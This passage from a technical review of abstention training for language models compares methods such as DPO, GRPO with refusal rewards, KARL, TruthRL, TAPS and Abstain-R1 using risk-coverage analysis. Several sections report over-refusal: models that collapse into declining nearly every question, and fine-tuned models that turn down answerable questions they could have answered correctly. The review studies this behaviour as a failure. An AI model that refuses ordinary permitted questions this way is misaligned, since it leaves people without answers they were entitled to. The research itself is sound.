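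They also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, starting from the same Llama model. After DPO, the model answered 43.7% of CRAG questions wrongly, about as many as before training. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs reduced this to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. DPO's high error rate is weak evidence for an explicit KL penalty, because the training data could explain it more simply. They labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The pairs for every other question compared a right answer with a wrong one, so few pairs can have taught the model to decline.

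### When refusals increase before answers improve

Gao and colleagues found that the same three-level reward could make a model refuse too much. They trained on Natural Questions, with short replies and no written reasoning, and used β = 0.001 for all their reinforcement learning. The table includes their alternative method, KARL. Each cell gives the shares of questions answered correctly, declined and answered wrongly, followed by precision.

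| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 (41%) | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 (34%) |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 (56%) | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 (37%) |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 (75%) | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 (70%) |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 (72%) | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 (52%) |

After training with the three-level reward, Qwen gave about half as many right answers as before. The run that rewarded only right answers shows how many more questions it could have learned to answer.

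Gao and colleagues trace the loss to the groups of eight responses that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. A refusal then always scores above the group average, so the update makes refusing more likely. The same happens in any group where wrong answers outnumber right ones. Refusing such a question is the correct decision at λ = 1, but the update also makes the model more likely to refuse other questions before training has improved its answers.

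At a batch size of 64, Llama reached 100% refusal early in training. At batch sizes of 128 and 256 it avoided complete refusal, although its accuracy still dropped early on. A batch size of 64 gives 300 updates in one pass over the data, compared with 75 at 256. A penalty of 0.001 therefore did not prevent collapse, and other training settings determined whether it occurred. Che and colleagues say that their theory of collapse explains this "abstention trap". One condition of the theory holds here, because both models were right less than half the time when they answered, so answering lost them points on average at λ = 1.

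TruthRL's training used the same reward and β, with a batch size of 64, and did not collapse. When Wei and colleagues tested their Llama model on Natural Questions without web pages, it declined 25% of questions, less than half the share in Gao and colleagues' version. The two differed in training questions, prompts and the use of written reasoning, any of which could explain the gap. Knowing λ and β is evidently not enough to predict coverage.

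The results also depend on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with simple rules, the trained model answered only 3.6% of CRAG questions, all of them wrongly. A grader that rejects correct answers makes answering seem unrewarding, which is one of the conditions for collapse. The divergence penalty did not correct this error.

KARL's reward for a refusal depends on the group of eight responses it belongs to. If at least one of them is right, a refusal loses a point, just as a wrong answer does. If none is right, a refusal earns a point. Training begins with a mixture of this reward and one that rewards only right answers, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to decline. In a controlled comparison with the same β, KARL gave more right answers than the fixed reward on both models.

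KARL also made the models more willing to guess. A model that always answers, with a 10% chance of being right, has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. In that case, KARL would penalise refusing, even though the model should decline at λ = 1. On Llama, KARL scores higher than the three-level reward if λ is below 1.5. On Qwen, it does so only if λ is below 0.75, because it adds 14.4 right answers and 19.1 wrong ones per 100 questions. KARL still does clearly better on both models by Gao and colleagues' own combined score.

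Their other experiments show how strongly the training data affect abstention. Llama declined only 0.5% of test questions after KARL training on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time. It declined 38.6% after training on questions it answered correctly about 10% of the time. In another run, the first stage rewarded only right answers. Refusals disappeared and never returned in the second stage, because the model no longer produced any for the new reward to reinforce. The original model had declined 6% of test questions, but the divergence penalty did not preserve this behaviour.

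### A small coefficient with different rewards and data

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to recognise questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. These differ from questions whose answers are outside the model's knowledge. The training consisted of supervised learning on 4,600 examples, then 100 steps of GRPO with β = 0.001. At this value, a divergence of 100 nats from the reference model reduces the reward by 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

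For answerable questions, the model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. For unanswerable ones, it received 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It also received a point for using the required format. About 70% of the training questions were answerable.

The table gives results on Liang and colleagues' own test. The first two columns show shares of answerable questions, and the last shows the share of unanswerable questions.

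| | Right | Wrongly declined | Rightly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Both, no penalty for wrongly declining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct refusals by 16 points beyond supervised training and the rate of wrong refusals by three points. Among the answerable questions that Abstain-R1 attempted, it got 71.9% right, compared with 60.1% for the original model. The 71.9% figure overstates its precision on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, because it also attempted 32% of the unanswerable ones, where any answer is wrong.

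Liang and colleagues list only one KL coefficient (β), yet their models declined between 0.5% and 36.2% of answerable questions. The reward for refusing and the presence of unanswerable questions therefore had large effects at a fixed β. None of the runs removed the penalty, so the comparisons do not show that it was useless.

### Training without the penalty

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed the KL penalty and used a separate control to keep the policy's choices varied. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. When they trained the original model with a refusal reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of questions, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever confidence is above 5%. With no reward for refusing, the same model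 learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. The experimenters first trained the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of 0.2, still without a KL penalty. This model answered 48.8% of questions correctly, declined 23.9% and had a precision of 64.9%. Without the supervised training, the same refusal reward led to 92.1% refusals and no correct answers, possibly because an untrained search agent rarely succeeds at first, while a refusal is rewarded immediately.

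Changing the reward also prevented collapse without a supervised start. The researchers tied the refusal reward to the model's estimated chance of answering each question and lowered it when refusals became too common. With their preferred setting, the model answered 45.9% of questions correctly, declined 24.6% and reached 59.1% precision. A KL penalty is therefore not necessary for selective abstention. The researchers did not repeat the fixed-reward run with the penalty restored, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have prevented that collapse.

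## Comparing trained abstention with a threshold on confidence

The trained models described so far answered anywhere from none to all of the questions, so their precision figures are hard to compare. It is fairer to compare each model's risk with that of a confidence filter set to the same coverage.

Tests of a reference term need this precaution too. In the earlier idealised test, where the chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising β from almost zero to 0.1 raised coverage from 50% to 60% and lowered precision from 75% to 70%. A perfect filter on the same model has a risk of c/2 at any coverage c, so it has the same precision at both coverages. The penalty therefore only moved the model along its risk-coverage curve. A reference term improves abstention only if it lowers the risk at a given coverage.

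To compare whole curves, Zhang and colleagues rank the N answers by confidence and compute

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N,

where R_k is the share of errors among the k most confident answers. Suppose a model gives four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the four risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52. The area also falls when the model gets more answers right, so a smaller area need not mean better-ranked answers.

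### Better answers or better choices

At a fixed coverage, training can lower risk by turning wrong answers into right ones or by improving the choice of what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by counting errors. The errors that remain are the starting model's errors, minus those that training corrected, plus the right answers it broke, minus the errors that abstention withheld. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

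r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong.

They applied this to TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues that rewards refusals more than errors. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL's coverage was 72.7%. The table compares TruthRL with three filters on the untrained model at the same coverage. The risks for the first two filters follow from the formula.

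| | G_ans | G_dis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Filter: average log-probability of the answer | 0 | 43.8% | 38% |
| Filter: model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0 | 75.4% | 26% |
| Filter: semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |

Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling ten more responses, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. Filtering by semantic entropy was as accurate as TruthRL at withholding wrong answers. Filtering by log-probability was little better than refusing at random, where about 40% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. Over three models and three datasets, G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's G_ans averaged 5.1%, so its advantage over the best filter came from better answers.

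One weakness of the decomposition is that G_dis depends on the starting model's answers. If training teaches the model an answer but the model still declines that question, the refusal counts as a good choice. This weakness does not affect the total risk.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If better answers explain the advantage, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a filter should work equally well. Zhang and colleagues call this recipe TAPS. They trained each model with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then set a threshold on its confidence. Their most consistent confidence estimate came from a logistic regression probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

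The table compares TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the incentive to refuse during training. It gives the average risk over nine combinations of model and dataset. Both filters use a probe, and all systems in the same row have the same coverage.

| Coverage matched to | Model trained to abstain | Starting model with filter | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
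| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

On average, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the untrained model. TruthRL beat that filter but not TAPS, which had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. TAPS's lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. TAPS was ahead by 5.1 points on that model, while TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two. The two methods are therefore about equally good on ordinary chat models, but a developer can change TAPS's coverage without retraining. The probe, however, needs thousands of answers labelled right or wrong.

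TruthRL, UCPO and the accuracy training all used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't test the effect of β.

Zhang and colleagues also added a probe to TruthRL for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination had nearly the same risk-coverage curve as TAPS. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better at low coverage, and TAPS was better near TruthRL's coverage. The probe can only withhold more answers, because the model gave no answers to the questions it declined.

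### An abrupt change in coverage

TruthRL's reward for refusing should control its coverage. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and s for a refusal, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + s)/2. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five values of s between −1 and 0. At −1, a refusal is as bad as an error, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where a model should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5%, coverage dropped sharply. Raising s further had little consistent effect:

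| Reward for refusing | Chance of being right needed to answer | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

The last three columns show coverage. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage even rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for refusing increased from −0.5 to 0.5.

Group normalisation could explain the jump. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question. Suppose four are wrong and one is a refusal with reward s. The refusal's reward is 0.8(1 + s) above the group average, and the standard deviation is 0.4(1 + s), so its normalised score is 2 for every s above −1. At s = −1 all five rewards are equal and the score is zero. On such a question, a reward of −0.9 therefore encourages refusal as strongly as a reward of 0.5. The value of s affects the update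 only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Wei and colleagues' smoother results on CRAG may come from a larger share of these mixed groups. This explanation follows from the standard GRPO formula, but neither team tested it.

### How training changes the confidence scores

A filter is only as good as the confidence it relies on, and training can change that confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured the effect with two statistics:

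- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.
- Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. Xie and colleagues sort the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.3.

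*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* points out that calibration and ranking can disagree. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that reports 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one is very badly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly. Ranking is enough for a filter that has to reach a given coverage, but a filter that applies Chow's threshold also needs calibration.

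Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The training data included examples of this self-assessment.

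| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages support this only for DPO's AUROC. Calibration error fell under both methods. They attribute this to higher accuracy, because when a model is nearly always certain, getting more answers right narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Supervised training did far more than either method to make confidence reliable.

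The drop in DPO's AUROC came almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. On TriviaQA, the task most like those in abstention research, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851 with DPO, 0.869 with GRPO and 0.908 with supervised training. The preference pairs may partly explain the GSM8K result. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected response was always an empty string rather than a wrong answer, so the pairs taught the model that a correct answer is better than silence.

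DPO used a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference, with β = 0.05, and GRPO had a KL coefficient of 0.001. Supervised training had no reference term. These differences came with different losses and learning rates, so the comparison is indirect evidence about the reference. The theory does suggest how β could matter, however. Suppose the model is right on a share q of questions that look alike to it, and v is its log-odds of saying "Yes" to its own answer. Supervised training is at its optimum when the probability of "Yes" equals q. The DPO loss is lowest at

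v = v₀ + ln[q/(1 − q)]/β,

where v₀ is the reference model's log-odds. With q = 0.7 and v₀ = 0, β = 1 gives a confidence of exactly 70%, whereas β = 0.05 multiplies the log-odds by 20 and gives more than 99.99999%. With GRPO, a reward of 1 for correct self-assessment and β = 0.001, the optimum is v₀ + (2q − 1)/β, or 400 nats. A weak reference term therefore allows extreme confidence. A strong one preserves the reference model's confidence, which helps only if that was accurate.

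Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into tenths by confidence and found that confidence did not match accuracy in the starting model or after DPO. The starting model was 98% confident in the fourth-lowest tenth, but only 34% of those answers were right. After DPO, confidence was 0% in the fourth-lowest tenth, where 27% of answers were right, and 100% in the sixth-lowest, where 62% were right. After supervised training, confidence was close to accuracy in both tenths. It was 31% in the fourth-lowest, where 23% of answers were right, and 64% in the sixth-lowest, where 64% were right.

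Such extreme scores make a threshold hard to use. Xie and colleagues used one to decide when the model should look up documents for a TriviaQA question. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers below the threshold from 25% to 31% for the starting model, and from 2% to 84% after supervised training. If the system withheld those answers instead of looking up documents, coverage could range only from 69% to 75% for the starting model, but from 16% to 98% after training.

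Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in TAPS. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine settings, but on Llama 3.1 8B it often made the model's own confidence signals much worse at ranking answers. A probe refitted after training was more stable. Across all the confidence estimates, accuracy training still reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, an improvement, in 28 of 36 cases. Tests that apply a filter to a trained model should therefore refit the filter after training, because an outdated filter may make the model look worse than it is.

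### A separate selector

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the original model, Qwen3-14B, gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The separate selector described earlier learned to predict which of these 8,000 answers matched the reference answer. Another 500 questions were used to convert the selector's scores into calibrated probabilities. The baseline was a filter based on the original model's judgement, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

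The selector's overall gain on TriviaQA (30.9% coverage against 20.2% for the filter, at a lower risk) combines two confidence thresholds. Results at each threshold are easier to interpret:

| Confidence required | | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Calibrated filter | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| 65% | Selector | 41% | 16.2% |
| 85% | Calibrated filter | 0.1% | 0% |
| 85% | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% |

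At the lower threshold the two systems have nearly the same coverage, so the seven-point difference in risk reflects better selection. Almost all the gain in average coverage comes from the higher threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, against 0.779 for the filter. A control that had the same 8,000 labels but could only rescale the original score did no better than the filter, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that the original score lacked.

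The same paper trained the answering model itself to abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The best variant averaged 27.6% coverage and 22.1% risk, so the selector at the 65% threshold answered more questions and got a smaller share of its answers wrong. The trained policy also hardly responded to the confidence requirement in its prompt. Raising the requirement from 65% to 85% reduced the policy's coverage by two points and the selector's by half. The runs were small, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, and longer training might have produced better results.

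On the NQ-Open questions, neither approach beat refusing everything. The selector answered 9.5% of them with a risk of 43.0%, while the filter answered 10.7% with a risk of 63.6%. The selector still ranked answers much better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but its probabilities were too high on the new dataset. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of its answers were right. Part of that shortfall arose because exact matching marked some correct answers as errors. A human review of 150 responses from the two datasets found 40 such cases, 19 of them from NQ-Open. Correcting these raised the selector's score to just below zero.

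### Fine-tuned models on a new kind of question

Fine-tuned models may also lose their advantage outside the setting they trained in. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote questions about the video game Minecraft from its online wiki. The models could consult the wiki's pages as they stood in March 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 questions, and another 300 questions concerned features documented only later. A good model should attempt the first group and report that it lacks the information for the second.

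Two of the fine-tuned models were versions of Trust-Align, which uses preference optimisation to teach a model to answer only from the documents it receives. The third was Abstain-R1, the reinforcement-learning model from the previous section. The last column gives the rate of declining unanswerable questions minus the rate of declining answerable ones. This difference is zero for a model that declines at random.

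| | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: attempted | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 33 points |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 53 points |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 52 points |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 61 points |

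The attempt rates for the first and third rows follow from the accuracy figures that Thakur and colleagues report. Trust-Align made both models decline far more questions of every kind. Their accuracy on the answerable questions they attempted hardly changed, from 50.3% to 52.2% for the smaller model and from 60.5% to 57.4% for the larger one. The share of all answerable questions that they got right fell by more than half, from 49.1% to 22.7% and from 57.9% to 24.5%. The smaller original model would have scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, so Trust-Align 3B declined many questions that the original model would have answered correctly.

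Most of Abstain-R1's apparent gain came from its prompt, which alone raised correct refusals by the untrained model from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training added 12 points and reduced attempts to answer by only 2.8 points.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between the two rates, not beyond it. They base this on a frontier formed by the best of 40 other configurations, many of them much larger models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Comparing different models this way is useful for choosing one, but it doesn't measure what training contributed. Abstain-R1 did improve on its own starting model given the same prompt, whereas Trust-Align did not.

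The benchmark also differs from the settings these methods were built for. Trust-Align trains models to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, while Thakur and colleagues also accept answers from the model's memory, and Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. Thakur and colleagues' frontier isn't a risk-coverage curve, because neither axis measures errors among the answers given. None of the comparisons varies the penalty for diverging from a reference model.

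### Training on the risk-coverage curve

The methods that did poorly at matched coverage reward individual decisions to answer or refuse. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* proposes a method, RLSR, that instead rewards the ranking of answers by confidence. RLSR has the model answer every question and state its confidence, as in Che and colleagues' confidence-reporting scheme. The developer sets the confidence threshold afterwards.

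The reward comes from rewriting the area under the curve so that each answer appears once. In the four-answer example, an error in the most confident answer raises all four risks, by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 in total. An error in the least confident one affects only the last, by 1/4. The weight of the answer ranked r-th from the bottom is in general

α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

The reward adds α for a right answer and subtracts α for a wrong one. Using the area alone would give every right answer a reward of zero, whatever its confidence. RLSR ranks the responses within each training batch because ranking the whole dataset at every step would be too slow.

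The paper reports substantially better risk-coverage trade-offs than training for correctness alone or with the Brier-score reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, both on the training tasks and on new ones. It also reports a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers than with the plain area as the reward. These gains suggest that training can improve the choice of which answers to withhold if the objective rewards that choice directly, but they are not evidence about the reference term.

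If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected reward under RLSR is α(2q − 1), which increases with rank whenever q is above 1/2. A possible drawback is that training pushes confidence up on all such questions, more strongly at q = 0.95 than at q = 0.6, with no level at which it stops. Under the Brier score, the push stops when confidence reaches q. A developer who wants to apply Chow's threshold would probably have to recalibrate RLSR's confidence first.

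### An experiment that would isolate the reference term

A decisive test would train the same model several times on the same questions with the same reward, changing only β. Values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would cover the commonly used range. All runs should use the same KL estimator and leave out division by the group's standard deviation, since either choice can change the effective penalty. The learning rate, batch size and number of generated responses should also stay fixed.

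Each value of β needs a second run that trains for accuracy alone, followed by a newly fitted confidence filter. If a larger β lowers risk at matched coverage in both kinds of run, the penalty is probably preserving the accuracy of the model's answers. If risk falls only in the runs that teach abstention, the penalty is improving the decision to decline.

An experimenter can trace a full risk-coverage curve for a model that has learned to refuse by using Che and colleagues' format, in which every response begins with a symbol for "answer" or "refuse". The log-odds of that symbol serve as a confidence score. Forcing the model to answer every test question then gives the risk at any coverage, and also shows over-refusal and lost knowledge. The results should include coverage, precision and overall correctness at the model's own operating point, and the measured divergence from the reference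 model, separately for answers and refusals.

The penalty's effect may also depend on the training questions. It may be small when answering every question earns points on average, and large when doing so loses points, because collapse is then possible. The experiment should cover both cases. It should also test the models on a second dataset not used in training, since the balance between answering and declining has often failed to carry over to new data.

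DPO needs a different design because setting β = 0 fixes the loss at ln 2, so the model learns nothing. The experimenter could keep DPO's β fixed and vary the weight γ of an added KL penalty, starting from zero. A separate run could set the reference margin Δ_ref to zero. If the experimenter also compares values of β, dividing the loss by β, as Kruzhilov suggests, would keep differences in training speed from confounding the comparison.

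Running enough seeds is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, making the error penalty follow the threshold in the prompt changed the average score per question by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019 in three pairs of runs, a mean of 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.048. If a change in β had an effect of that size with the same variation, it would take about 14 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The size of the test set is a smaller problem. With 50% coverage and 20% risk, the standard error of the risk is about 1.3 percentage points on 2,000 questions and 0.5 on the 11,313 in the TriviaQA test set.
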